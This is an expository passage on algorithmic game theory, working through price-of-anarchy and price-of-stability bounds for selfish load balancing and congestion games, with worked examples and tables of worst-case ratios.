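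On m identical machines, the ratio of a mixed equilibrium's expected makespan to the optimal makespan, OPT, is at most of order log m/log log m. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou showed that each machine's expected load is at most (2 − 1/m)·OPT, but the inequality they used to limit random fluctuations gave only a bound of order √(m log m) on the ratio. Because a machine's load is a sum of independent contributions, none larger than OPT, a sharper inequality bounds the probability that the load exceeds j·OPT by (2e/j)^j, for j above 2. Multiplied by m to cover all machines, this bound is still small when j is a suitable multiple of log m/log log m.

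In a fully mixed equilibrium, every job uses every machine with positive probability. Gairing and colleagues conjectured that such an equilibrium is always the worst one on identical machines. Fischer and Vöcking, in *On the Structure and Complexity of Worst-Case Equilibria*, disproved the conjecture and showed that the fully mixed equilibrium can be far from the worst.

The fully mixed equilibrium does not always have the largest expected makespan. Consider a game with a million machines, 100 jobs of weight 1, and a huge number of tiny jobs with total weight 999,900. OPT is 1. In the fully mixed equilibrium, the tiny jobs spread almost evenly and the 100 large jobs rarely share a machine, so the expected makespan is about 2. In another equilibrium, the large jobs choose at random among only 100 machines, and the tiny jobs give each of the other machines a load of 1. A large job's expected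 cost is 1.99 on any of the 100 machines and would be 2 on any other, so it stays. The expected makespan in this equilibrium is just over 4, and it grows without limit in larger versions of the game.

### Machines of different speeds

When machines differ in speed, an equilibrium can leave jobs on slow machines. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou showed that with two machines the ratio can reach the golden ratio, φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. Let the speeds be 1 and φ, and let the jobs have weights 1 and φ. If the heavy job uses the fast machine and the light job the slow one, both finish at time 1. If they swap places, the heavy job finishes at time φ. It would gain nothing by joining the light job on the fast machine, where it would finish at (1 + φ)/φ, which also equals φ. The light job finishes at time 1/φ and would finish later if it moved.

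With many machines, even pure equilibria can have an arbitrarily high ratio. Czumaj and Vöcking (2002), in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria*, settled how fast it grows. Fiat, Kaplan and colleagues (2007), in *Strong Price of Anarchy for Machine Load Balancing*, describe their example, which arranges the machines in layers. Each layer has machines half as fast as those in the layer before, and one job fewer on each. This is the version with four layers:

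| Layer | Machines | Speed | Jobs on each machine | Weight of each job | Completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

A job on the fastest machine finishes at time 3. If it moved to a machine in the next layer, it would add 2 units of time to the 2 already there and finish at time 4. Slower layers are worse, and the same holds for jobs that start in the other layers, so this is an equilibrium. But each layer has as many machines as there are jobs in the layer before. If every job moves to its own machine in the next layer, they all finish at time 2.

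Longer versions of the example start with ℓ jobs on the fastest machine and have an equilibrium makespan of ℓ, while OPT is still at most 2. The number of machines m grows roughly like ℓ!, so the ratio of equilibrium makespan to OPT grows in proportion to log m/log log m. An equilibrium makespan of 10 requires nearly 10 million machines.

A counting argument shows that pure equilibria are no worse than this order. Scale the weights so that OPT is 1. Let N_k be the largest number such that each of the N_k fastest machines has a completion time of at least k.

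1. Take any job on the N_{k+1} fastest machines. Its cost is at least k + 1.
2. The next machine after the N_k fastest has a completion time below k. Since the job does not gain by moving there, it would need more than 1 unit of time on that machine, and on any slower one.
3. The best assignment finishes at time 1, so it must place all these jobs on the N_k fastest machines.
4. These jobs keep N_{k+1} machines busy for at least k + 1 units of time. To finish the same work in 1 unit, with extra machines that are no faster, the best assignment needs at least (k + 1)·N_{k+1} machines. So N_k ≥ (k + 1)·N_{k+1}.

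Suppose an equilibrium has makespan C, measured in units of the optimal makespan, OPT. The fastest machine then has a completion time of at least C − 1. Any job would need at most 1 unit of time there, so if the machine finished earlier, a job on the last machine to finish would gain by moving to it. Multiplying the inequalities for all levels gives m ≥ c!, where m is the number of machines and c is C − 1 rounded down. For 10 million machines, c is at most 10, so the makespan is less than 12 times OPT.

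A high ratio also requires very unequal speeds. *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games* (Chen and Huang, 2025) lists a second upper bound for pure equilibria, of order log(fastest speed / slowest speed). In the layered example, the fastest machine is 2^ℓ times as fast as the slowest.

For mixed equilibria, Czumaj and Vöcking proved that the worst ratio is of order log m/log log log m, slightly higher than for pure equilibria. A rough calculation explains the third logarithm. Unequal speeds can raise a machine's expected completion time to x·OPT, where x is of order log m/log log m, and the players' random choices make the actual time fluctuate around this expectation. If the load consists of many small independent jobs, the completion time exceeds j·OPT with probability at most about (e·x/j)^j. Among m machines, some may therefore reach a completion time of j·OPT for the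 j at which m·(e·x/j)^j = 1, which is of order log m/log log log m.

### Different menus

If jobs of equal weight share a menu of identical machines, every pure equilibrium has makespan OPT, because the loads differ by at most one job. With different menus, the makespan can exceed OPT even when all jobs and machines are identical. Suppose every weight and speed in the layered table is 1, and each job can use only the machines in its own layer and the next. The loads are still 3, 2, 1 and 0. A job on the first machine would still face a load of 2 + 1 = 3 if it moved to the next layer, so it has no reason to move, and the same reasoning applies to the other jobs. If every job moved to its own machine in the next layer, the makespan would be 1, so the ratio is 3 with 16 machines.

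The worst case for pure equilibria on identical machines is again of order log m/log log m, even if jobs have different weights. The counting argument still works if N_k is the number of machines with a load of at least k. If a job's equilibrium cost is at least k + 1, the best assignment cannot place it on a machine whose equilibrium load is below k, because the job weighs at most 1 and would gain by moving there.

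The loss is much greater when jobs differ in weight and menu and machines also differ in speed. Consider four machines with speeds 6, 6, 3 and 1, and three jobs that can each use two of them:

| Weight | Machine in the best assignment | Completion time | Machine in equilibrium | Completion time | Completion time after moving back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
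| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each job occupies the machine that the next job should use, and no job gains by moving back alone. The ratio is 3, and longer chains of this kind reach a ratio of m − 1 with m machines.

The ratio is always below m. When the machines are sorted by their completion times in equilibrium, from highest to lowest, no gap between neighbours exceeds OPT. Suppose one did. If the best assignment put a job from above the gap on a machine below it, the job would need at most OPT there and would gain by moving. The best assignment therefore keeps all the jobs above the gap on the same group of machines. But every machine in this group runs for longer than OPT in equilibrium, so the group cannot finish the same work by OPT, as the best assignment must. The lowest completion time is below OPT whenever the makespan exceeds OPT, because the machines cannot all run for OPT or longer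 when one runs for more. The makespan is the lowest completion time plus the m − 1 gaps, so it is less than m·OPT.

### Unrelated machines

On *unrelated machines*, the time each job needs can vary from machine to machine in any way. For instance, one program may need a fast processor and another a large memory. The load a job adds depends on both the job and the machine, so ordinary weighted congestion games do not cover these games.

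The price of anarchy for pure equilibria is now unbounded, even with two jobs and two machines:

| | Time on machine A | Time on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 1 | T |
| Job 2 | T | 1 |

The best assignment puts job 1 on A and job 2 on B, for a makespan of 1. If the jobs are swapped, each has a cost of T. Either job would have a cost of T + 1 if it moved alone, so this is an equilibrium, and T can be as large as we like. The argument for a bound of m fails here because the total work is no longer fixed. It is 2 in the best assignment and 2T in this equilibrium.

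Each of these games nevertheless has an optimal pure equilibrium. If jobs make improving moves from an assignment with the smallest makespan, each move leaves both machines involved with completion times below the moving job's old cost. The makespan therefore never rises, and by the dictionary-order argument for weighted players, the moves must end at an equilibrium. The price of stability is therefore 1, but Chen and Huang note that finding either the best or the worst equilibrium is NP-hard.

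### What coalitions rule out

In the example with two unrelated machines, both jobs would gain if they swapped places. In *Strong price of anarchy*, Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2009) therefore compare OPT with the worst strong equilibrium instead of the worst pure equilibrium. They call this ratio the *strong price of anarchy* and argue that it measures the loss that remains when players can coordinate but have no central planner. They also prove that, for unrelated machines, some assignment with the smallest makespan is always a strong equilibrium, so a strong equilibrium always exists.

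The bad equilibrium of Game 2, with loads 6, 3 and 3, is not strong. The two large jobs can move to the other two machines, one to each, while one small job from each of those machines moves to the first. The loads become 2, 5 and 5. The large jobs' costs fall from 6 to 5, and the costs of the small jobs that moved fall from 3 to 2.

Andelman and colleagues showed that for m unrelated machines, the strong price of anarchy is between m and 2m − 1. Fiat and colleagues then proved that it is exactly m. Their proof sorts the machines by completion time in equilibrium.

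- The lowest completion time is at most OPT. Otherwise, all jobs could switch to the best assignment together and all would gain.
- The completion time never drops by more than OPT from one machine to the next. Suppose it did, and let all jobs above the gap move to their machines in the best assignment. Those that cross the gap add at most OPT to a machine below it. Those that stay above the gap find only other members of the group there, so their cost is at most OPT. Everyone in the group would gain.

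The makespan is the sum of the lowest completion time and the m − 1 gaps between successive completion times, and this sum is at most m·OPT. An example with three machines shows that a strong equilibrium can reach this bound. In the example, a dash marks a machine that the job cannot use.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Job 2 | – | 1 | 3 |
| Job 3 | 1 | – | 1 |

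In the best assignment, job 1 is on machine 1, job 2 on machine 2 and job 3 on machine 3, and all finish at time 1. In the bad equilibrium, job 3 finishes at time 1 on machine 1, job 1 at time 2 on machine 2, and job 2 at time 3 on machine 3. Job 3 already finishes as early as it can, so it cannot gain by joining a coalition. As long as job 3 stays on machine 1, job 1 cannot gain by moving there, and as long as job 1 stays on machine 2, job 2 cannot gain by moving either.

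*Selfish Jobs with Favorite Machines* (2017) gives tight bounds, with and without coalitions, for a setting between machines that differ only in speed and fully unrelated machines.

The guarantee depends on how many jobs can coordinate. If coalitions have fewer than m members, the ratio is still unbounded. For example, put m jobs in a circle, each on the machine that suits the next one, so that nobody gains unless all m move together. For coalitions of up to k jobs, with k at least m, Fiat and colleagues proved that the worst ratio lies between

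(m − 1)(n − m + 1)/(k − m + 1) and 2m(n − m + 1)/(k − m + 2).

For 100 jobs on ten unrelated machines, this gives the following bounds:

| Largest coalition | Worst ratio is at least | Worst ratio is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | no limit | no limit |
| 10 | 819 | 910 |
| 20 | 74 | 152 |
| 50 | 20 | 43 |

If all 100 jobs can coordinate, the ratio is at most 10.

On machines that differ only in speed, coalitions reduce the loss much less. Fiat and colleagues show that the layered equilibrium is not strong once the fastest machine has more than eight jobs. Suppose it has ten, and they move to ten different machines two layers down. Each raises the completion time there from 8 to 12, but three of the original jobs on each of these machines move to the fastest machine, which lowers it to 9. The ten jobs gain because they previously finished at time 10. The 30 smaller jobs also gain because they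 now finish at time 7.5 instead of 8.

To prevent such exchanges, Fiat and colleagues divide each layer into about log ℓ smaller ones with the same number of jobs per machine, again halving the speed at each step. Machines two of the original layers down are then so slow that a job would take longer there alone than on its current machine. The new equilibrium is strong, and its makespan is still ℓ while OPT is at most 2, but the construction needs many more machines. They proved that the strong price of anarchy on related machines is of order log m/(log log m)², which still grows without limit.

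All these results assume that coalitions do not randomise their moves. Andelman and colleagues found that if jobs and coalitions can randomise, a game with at least five identical machines and more than three times as many identical jobs has no strong equilibrium.

### Jobs that arrive one at a time

If jobs choose in sequence and cannot move later, they may reach an assignment that is not an equilibrium of the original game. Suppose each arriving job picks the least loaded machine. On three identical machines, six jobs of size 1 produce loads of 2, 2 and 2, and a job of size 3 then raises one load to 5. OPT is 3, so the ratio is 5/3, above the limit of 3/2 for pure equilibria. A small job on the machine with load 5 would now benefit from moving but cannot.

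Chen and Huang prove that the worst ratio for this greedy rule on m identical machines is exactly 2 − 1/m. Let w be the weight of the last job to join the machine with the largest final load. When it arrived, the lowest load was at most the average, (W − w)/m. The makespan is therefore at most

(W − w)/m + w = W/m + (1 − 1/m)·w ≤ (2 − 1/m)·OPT.

The example above attains this for m = 3. In general, m(m − 1) jobs of size 1 followed by one job of size m attain it.

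Jobs that anticipate later arrivals may not choose greedily. Suppose jobs of sizes 2, 1 and 3 arrive in that order at two identical machines, and all jobs on a machine finish together. If the job of size 1 takes the empty machine, the job of size 3 will join it there, and both will finish at time 4. If it joins the job of size 2 instead, the last job will take the empty machine, and the job of size 1 will finish at time 3. This choice also lowers the makespan from 4 to 3. Chen and Huang report that Hassin and Yovel proved a worst case of 2 − 1/m for players who anticipate in this way, whatever the order of arrival.

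Sequential choice also prevents the bad outcome in the example with two unrelated jobs. The first player takes the machine that suits its job, knowing that the other will then do the same. Sequential choice helps less when there are more jobs. Chen and Huang cite a result that the worst ratio for far-sighted players on unrelated machines grows at least in proportion to the number of jobs.

### Several stages in a row

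In December 2025, Chen and Huang extended the analysis to jobs that pass through several stages in a fixed order, as a car body goes through welding, painting and assembly. The machines within a stage are identical, but speeds can differ between stages. Each machine serves jobs in order of arrival, and when a job reaches a stage, it chooses the machine with the lowest load.

In a single stage, this greedy choice is the best a job can do, because later arrivals cannot delay it. With several stages it may not be, because a job's choice can affect when other jobs reach the next stage. Greedy choices therefore need not form an equilibrium, so Chen and Huang suggest calling the ratio of the greedy makespan to OPT a "price of greediness". They still study greedy choices because players with limited computing power may choose this way, and because a central scheduler might use the same simple rule.

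They prove that the worst ratio lies between 2 − 1/m_max and 3 − 1/m_max, where m_max is the number of machines in the largest stage. A single stage already reaches the lower bound, and adding other stages that are extremely fast hardly changes it. For the upper bound, they show that the last completion time is at most the sum of two parts:

- the time that the stage with the least total capacity needs to process all the jobs, which is at most OPT;
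- for each stage, at most 2 − 1/m_max times the largest job's processing time there.

The largest job has to pass through every stage even in the best schedule, so its processing times add up to at most OPT. The second part is therefore at most (2 − 1/m_max)·OPT, however many stages there are. If the largest stage has ten machines, the worst-case makespan under greedy choices is between 1.9 and 2.9 times OPT.

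## Efficiency measured by total cost

The total cost is less sensitive than the makespan to a single crowded machine. The worst equilibrium of Game 2, with loads of 6, 3 and 3, has a makespan 50% above the minimum. Its total cost is 6² + 3² + 3² = 54, which is only 9/8 of the minimum of 48, achieved with a load of 4 on every machine.

The inefficiency in Game 2 is mild because its machines are identical and every job can use any of them. When resources have different cost functions or players can choose from different sets of resources, the ratio can exceed 4/3, the upper bound for a continuum of players with affine costs. Below, players are unsplittable, affine costs are again written a_r·x + b_r, and equilibria are pure unless stated otherwise.

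### Upper bounds for affine costs

Let x_r be the loads in an equilibrium of unweighted players, y_r the loads in the best assignment, and C the total cost. A player who uses resource r in equilibrium and s in the best assignment does not gain by moving to s, so c_r(x_r) ≤ c_s(x_s + 1). In the sum of these inequalities over all players, each resource appears on the right once for every player who uses it in the best assignment:

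C(x) ≤ Σ_r y_r · c_r(x_r + 1) = Σ_r [a_r · y_r(x_r + 1) + b_r · y_r].

Loads are whole numbers, and for all whole numbers x and y that are at least zero,

y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

If y = 1, the right-hand side exceeds the left by (x − 1)(x − 2)/3, which is never negative for a whole number x. If y is 2 or more, the difference is at least (11/12)y² − y, which is positive. Substituting the inequality gives C(x) ≤ (5/3)·C(y) + (1/3)·C(x), and therefore

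C(x) ≤ (5/2) · C(y).

If player i has weight w_i, we multiply its inequality by w_i before adding. The right-hand side then contains a_r·w_i(x_r + w_i) for each player on r in the best assignment. The squares of these players' weights add up to at most y_r², so

C(x) ≤ C(y) + Σ_r a_r · x_r · y_r ≤ C(y) + √(C(x) · C(y)).

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If ρ is the ratio C(x)/C(y), this says that ρ ≤ 1 + √ρ. So √ρ is at most the golden ratio φ ≈ 1.618, and

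ρ ≤ φ² = (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618.

Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein proved both bounds in 2005, and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias independently proved the 5/2 bound. Both bounds hold for all congestion games, including those in which a strategy combines several resources.

With several resources per strategy, three players are enough for the ratio to reach 5/2. In one example, the players sit in a circle, each owns two resources, g and h, and every resource has a cost equal to its load. Each player can use either its own g and h, or the next player's g and the h of both other players. If all use their own pair, each has a cost of 2 and the total is 6. If all choose the second option, each g has one user and each h has two, so each player has a cost of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the total is 15. A player who switched alone to its own pair would still have a cost of 2 + 3 = 5, so this is an equilibrium, with a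 ratio of 15/6 = 5/2.

### Why single resources do not help

Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2010), in *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing*, showed that with affine costs the worst-case ratio is no lower in singleton games than in general congestion games, even though singleton strategies cannot partly overlap. The ratio in singleton games can be arbitrarily close to 5/2 without weights and to 2.618 with weights. Gairing and Schoppmann (2007), in *Total Latency in Singleton Congestion Games*, proved that the worst-case ratio is also no lower in singleton games for polynomial costs of any degree.

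Their example for unweighted players is a graph in which each node is a resource and each edge is a player who must choose one of its two endpoints. For affine costs, the graph is a complete binary tree with k levels of branching, extended from each leaf by a path of k links.

The top node of the tree has cost function x, and the cost function is multiplied by 2/3 at each level down. The first node of a path has the same cost function as the tree node above it. After that, the cost function halves at each step, except that the last two nodes of a path have the same cost function.

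In the bad equilibrium, every player chooses its upper endpoint. Each tree node has a load of 2, and each path node has a load of 1, except for the last, which is empty. No player gains by moving to its lower endpoint. If the cost function at a tree node is a·x, each player there has cost 2a. Moving down to another tree node would raise the load there to 3 and give the player a cost of 3 · (2/3)a = 2a. On a path, a player has cost a and would have cost 2 · (a/2) = a after moving down.

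If every player chooses its lower endpoint instead, every node has a load of 1 except the top node, which is empty. The table gives the total costs for large k, as multiples of (4/3)^k.

| Part of the graph | Load in equilibrium | Load in the best assignment | Total cost in equilibrium | Total cost in the best assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree | 2 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| paths | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| both | | | 15 | 6 |

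With k = 10, the game has 12,286 players and a ratio of 2.48. The inequality behind the 5/2 bound is an equality for the loads in the table, 2 against 1 and 1 against 1. No finite singleton game reaches 5/2 exactly. It would need these loads on every resource with a positive cost, but both assignments contain the same number of players, so no resource could have two players in equilibrium and one in the best assignment. The long paths keep the unavoidable imbalance small compared with the total.

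With weighted players, an equilibrium on a simple chain of resources can cost nearly φ² ≈ 2.62 times as much as another assignment, where φ is the golden ratio. Player i has weight φ^i and can use resource i or i + 1, and resource r costs x/φ^(2r) per unit of weight at load x. In the equilibrium, each player i uses resource i and pays φ^(−i) per unit. Moving to resource i + 1 would not lower this cost, because the load there would become φ^i + φ^(i+1) = φ^(i+2) and the cost per unit would again be φ^(−i). Each player therefore adds exactly 1 to the total cost. If every player instead used resource i + 1, each would be alone there and add only 1/φ². The last resource needs a higher cost to keep the last player from moving, but this barely changes the ratio in a long chain. With 100 players, the equilibrium costs 2.58 times as much as the alternative.

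In the chain, each player can choose between only two resources. Gairing and Schoppmann also studied weighted players who all choose from the same set of resources, but their example for linear costs only approached a ratio of 2. Later work closed the gap for polynomial costs, and Bilò and Vinci extended the result to other cost functions. They replace the chain with a tree in which every resource has n others below it. In equilibrium, n players of equal weight share each resource. In the best assignment, each of these players instead has one of the n resources below to itself.

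All players can now use any resource, but none gains by switching. Moving one level down leaves a player's cost unchanged, and moving to another resource on its own level or above gives a cost at least as high. Two or more levels down, the loads are so small that the player's own weight would raise the cost far above its current cost, provided n is large. This last step requires costs that grow without limit as load increases.

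Bilò and Vinci explain why graphs of this kind can have the same worst ratio as congestion games of any structure. They find the worst ratio using a linear program with two constraints. One sets the total cost of the best assignment to 1, and the other is the sum of all the players' equilibrium conditions. A linear program with two constraints has an optimal solution with at most two positive variables, which here means at most two kinds of resource. The upper part of the graph uses one kind and the lower part uses the other.

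For unweighted players with different menus, the argument works for every class of cost functions that is closed under multiplication by positive constants. For weighted players, the class must also be closed under rescaling of the load. The result also covers approximate equilibria. If weighted players with affine costs tolerate costs up to 10% above the lowest available, the worst ratio rises from 2.618 to about 3.01, whether or not each player is restricted to a single resource.

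This conclusion depends on the choice of social cost. In *Nash Social Welfare in Selfish and Online Load Balancing*, Bilò, Monaco and colleagues (2020) measure an assignment by the geometric mean of the players' costs. By this measure, the price of anarchy with linear costs is n for general congestion games with n players but 2 for singleton games.

### A common menu without weights

If unweighted players share a menu, the worst ratio falls from 5/2 to 4/3, the value for a continuum. Call a resource overloaded if its equilibrium load x_r is above its load y_r in the best assignment, and underloaded if it is below. To turn the equilibrium into the best assignment, we move players from overloaded resources to underloaded ones. With a common menu, any player on an overloaded resource r could have moved to any underloaded resource s, so

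c_r(x_r) ≤ c_s(x_s + 1) ≤ c_s(y_s).

The second step holds because loads are whole numbers, so y_s is at least x_s + 1. The players we move therefore pay no more in equilibrium than in the best assignment. Players who stay on an underloaded resource also pay no more. The only possible loss comes from the y_r players who stay on each overloaded resource:

C(x) ≤ C(y) + Σ y_r · [c_r(x_r) − c_r(y_r)],

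where the sum runs over the overloaded resources. With affine costs, this sum is at most C(x)/4, as in the proof for nonatomic players, so the ratio is at most 4/3. For other cost functions, the proof gives the nonatomic bound in the same way.

Game 1 reaches this limit with four unit players. If all of them use A, the total cost is 16, compared with 12 for the best split. The limit can also be reached without a constant cost. Suppose two players choose between resources that cost x and 2x. If both use the first, each has a cost of 2 and neither gains by moving. The total is 4, but it would be 3 if they used different resources. With a continuum of players and the same cost functions, the equilibrium would minimize total cost.

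The proof depends on both assumptions. If menus differ, a player on an overloaded resource may be unable to reach any underloaded one. In the tree example, filling the ends of the paths requires a chain of players to move, and the cost falls at each link. If players have weights, a heavy player may avoid an underloaded resource because of the load it would add, which can exceed the gap between x_s and y_s.

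*Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths* (Fotakis, 2008) reports two independent proofs of the nonatomic bound for unweighted players on parallel links, one by Caragiannis and colleagues. It extends the bound to players who travel between the same two points of an extension-parallel network, which can be built from single links by placing parts side by side or adding one link before or after a part.

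The bound fails in more complex networks, even if all players have the same routes. In *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing*, Correa, de Jong and colleagues give an upper limit of (5n − 2)/(2n + 1) for n players with affine costs. This is 1.6 for two players and 2.29 for ten, and it approaches 5/2. Restricting players to single resources therefore lowers the worst ratio when players are unweighted and all have the same options. According to Bilò and Vinci, this is the only such case when resources are not identical.

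### Identical resources

The tree example relies on costs that shrink from level to level, so it no longer works when all resources have the same cost function. If unweighted players also choose from the same set of resources, equilibrium loads differ by at most one, and with polynomial costs every equilibrium minimizes total cost.

When players have different menus, loads can still fall by one from each layer of resources to the next. In the layered example used for the makespan, one machine has three jobs, three have two, six have one and six are empty. If cost equals load, the total cost in equilibrium is 9 + 12 + 6 = 27. Giving each of the 15 jobs its own machine reduces the total to 15, so the ratio is 1.8. With more layers, the ratio approaches 2. Suri, Tóth and Zhou found games with a slightly higher ratio, 2.012, and Caragiannis and colleagues proved that this is the limit for linear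 costs.

For weighted jobs that can use any of m identical machines with cost equal to load, the limit is 9/8. Let L be the highest load of any machine with at least two jobs in equilibrium. As in the proof for the makespan, every machine then has a load of at least L/2. A machine with a load above L has a single job. That job would also be alone in the best assignment, so such machines only bring the ratio closer to 1, and we can leave them out. Every remaining load x_r is between L/2 and L, which gives

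(x_r − L/2)(L − x_r) ≥ 0, or x_r² ≤ (3/2)·L·x_r − L²/2.

Let A be the average load and let t = L/A. Averaging the inequality over the machines shows that the mean squared load is at most (3t/2 − t²/2)·A². The factor in brackets is largest at t = 3/2, where it equals 9/8. No assignment has a mean squared load below A², so the total cost is at most 9/8 times the minimum. In Game 2, A is 4, L is 6 and the other loads are 3, so every step holds with equality.

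If weighted jobs can choose from different sets of machines, making the machines identical lowers the worst ratio little or not at all. Bilò and Vinci report that with identical machines and linear costs, this ratio is still at least 5/2, and the general upper bound is 2.618.

### The cases compared

The table gives the price of anarchy for polynomial costs of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients. The two rows with dashes cover affine costs only, and "mixed" means the resources may have different cost functions.

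| Players | Menus | Resources | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nonatomic | same or different | mixed | 1.333 | 1.626 | 1.896 | 2.151 |
| unweighted | same | mixed | 1.333 | 1.626 | 1.896 | 2.151 |
| unweighted | different | mixed | 2.5 | 9.583 | 41.54 | 267.6 |
| weighted | same or different | mixed | 2.618 | 9.909 | 47.82 | 277 |
| unweighted | same | identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
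| unweighted | different | identical | 2.012 | – | – | – |
| weighted | same | identical | 1.125 | 1.412 | 1.946 | 2.895 |
| weighted | different | identical | 2.5 to 2.618 | – | – | – |

The differences between the cases grow quickly with the degree. At degree 4, the total cost with weighted players can be 277 times the minimum, but it stays below three times the minimum if the resources are identical and every player can use any of them.

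The fourth row equals Φ_d^(d+1), where Φ_d is the positive solution of (x + 1)^d = x^(d+1). Φ_1 is the golden ratio. The chain example extends to higher degrees if player i has weight Φ_d^i and resource r has cost function x^d / Φ_d^((d+1)r). For large d, the worst ratio grows roughly like (d/log d)^(d+1), but it grows like 2^d/d when weighted players all choose from the same set of identical resources.

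When players have a common menu, randomising can raise the worst-case ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost. Suppose m unit jobs each choose one of m identical machines with equal probability. Each job expects to share its machine with (m − 1)/m others, so its expected cost is 2 − 1/m, compared with 1 if every job had its own machine. Gairing and Schoppmann prove that the ratio stays below 2 for unweighted players with a common menu and affine costs. With weighted players, it can exceed 2.036 even if costs are linear and there are only five players. When menus differ, randomising does not raise the worst-case limits of 5/2 and 2.618.

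### The best equilibrium

The games above can also have much better equilibria. For unweighted players, Rosenthal's potential leads to one. If c_r is a polynomial of degree d, the sum c_r(1) + … + c_r(x_r) is at most x_r·c_r(x_r) and at least that amount divided by d + 1. The potential Φ is therefore between C/(d + 1) and C. For the equilibrium x that minimises Φ,

C(x) ≤ (d + 1)·Φ(x) ≤ (d + 1)·Φ(y) ≤ (d + 1)·C(y).

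The price of stability is thus at most d + 1, while the price of anarchy grows faster than exponentially in d. For affine costs, the price of stability over all unweighted congestion games is about 1.577. For weighted players with affine costs, the potential given earlier is between C/2 and C, so the price of stability is at most 2.

For unweighted players who can all use the same resources, the price of stability with affine costs is also 4/3. The better equilibrium of Game 1 has three players on A and costs 13, which is 13/12 of the minimum. But if B costs 4.01 instead of 4, a player on B always wants to leave, so the only equilibrium has all four players on A. The ratio is then 16/12.02, or about 1.331, and it approaches 4/3 as the cost of B falls toward 4.

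For weighted players with costs of higher degree, even the best equilibrium can be very bad. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games*, prove this with a chain of resources that has a single equilibrium. In the version for cubic costs, player i has weight 2^(i−1) and can use resource i or resource i + 1. The first and last resources always cost 27. Every resource r in between costs (x/2^(r−2))³, which gives these costs:

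| Who is on resource r | Cost |
|---|---|
| player r − 1 alone | 1 |
| player r alone | 8 |
| both | 27 |

If every player i stays on resource i, the first has a cost of 27 and the others have a cost of 8. Player 1's cost on resource 2 is never more than 27, so it moves there. Player 2 would then have a cost of 27 if it stayed, so it moves to resource 3, and so on down the chain. Everyone except the last player then has a cost of 1. The last player has a cost of 27, and its weight is greater than that of all the others combined. With ten players, the total cost rises from 8,203 to 14,335, a ratio of about 1.75. Some of these moves leave the player's cost unchanged, but slightly reducing the cost at each step of the chain makes every move a strict improvement and rules out any other equilibrium.

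For degree d, the same construction gives a price of stability of at least 2^(d+1) · d^d/(d + 1)^(d+1). The table compares this lower bound with the upper bound for unweighted players.

| Degree | Unweighted players: at most | Weighted players: at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 7 | 7.25 |
| 10 | 11 | 71.8 |
| 20 | 21 | about 37,600 |

If weighted players can combine several resources, Christodoulou and colleagues find a much higher lower bound on the price of stability, close to (Φ_d/2)^(d+1) for large d. Their only upper bound for weighted singleton games of general degree is the price of anarchy, Φ_d^(d+1), so they leave open whether limiting each player to one resource improves the best equilibrium.

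Total cost can be lower if players pass up some chances to reduce their own cost. Christodoulou and colleagues show that no player in the best assignment could cut its cost by more than a factor of d + 1. In a singleton game, if a player of weight w left resource r, the total cost there would fall by at least w·c_r(y_r). If it joined s, the total cost there would rise by at most (d + 1)·w·c_s(y_s + w), because the slope of x·c(x) is at most (d + 1)·c(x) for a polynomial of degree d. The move cannot lower the total cost of the best assignment, so c_r(y_r) ≤ (d + 1)·c_s(y_s + w). The best assignment is therefore stable if players move only when they can cut their cost by more than this factor. But if players ignore only improvements smaller than a fixed factor α, the lower bound on the price of stability still grows exponentially with d, roughly like (1 + 1/α)^d/d.

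### Players who arrive once and never move

Some players arrive one at a time and cannot switch later, even if another resource would then cost them less. Examples are customers who sign a long contract and jobs that cannot migrate between servers. Bilò and Vinci compare two rules for how such players choose. A selfish player takes the resource with the lowest cost to itself at that moment, and a cooperative player takes the one that raises the total cost least. In Game 1, cooperative players reach the split with the lowest total cost. The first two choose A, raising the total by 1 and 3. The next two choose B, where each raises the total by 4, because a third player on A would raise it by 5. When the players are selfish, at least three of the four choose A.

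For weighted players with affine costs, the argument behind the 2.618 bound also limits both rules. Loads only grow, so a player who chose resource r over s would have paid at most c_s(x_s + w_i) on s, where x_s is the final load. If the players are selfish, the costs they see on arrival, multiplied by their weights, add up to at least half of the final total cost. With ρ as the ratio of this total to the minimum,

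ρ/2 ≤ 1 + √ρ, so ρ ≤ 4 + 2√3 ≈ 7.464.

If they are cooperative, the increases add up to exactly the final total cost, but each increase on a linear resource includes the harm to players already there. The inequality becomes

ρ ≤ 1 + 2√ρ, so ρ ≤ 3 + 2√2 ≈ 5.828.

Bilò and Vinci proved that singleton games can come arbitrarily close to a ratio of 7.464, which settled a question that had been open even for general congestion games. The table gives the worst ratios for singleton games with different menus. These ratios are the same as those for all congestion games.

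| Degree | Unweighted, selfish | Unweighted, cooperative | Weighted, selfish | Weighted, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.236 | 5.667 | 7.464 | 5.828 |
| 2 | 37.58 | 55.46 | 90.3 | 56.94 |
| 3 | 527.3 | 755.2 | 1,521 | 780.2 |

Cooperation lowers the worst ratio for weighted players but raises it for unweighted ones. A cooperative player minimises the total cost of the players who have arrived so far, but that choice may not keep the total low once everyone has arrived.

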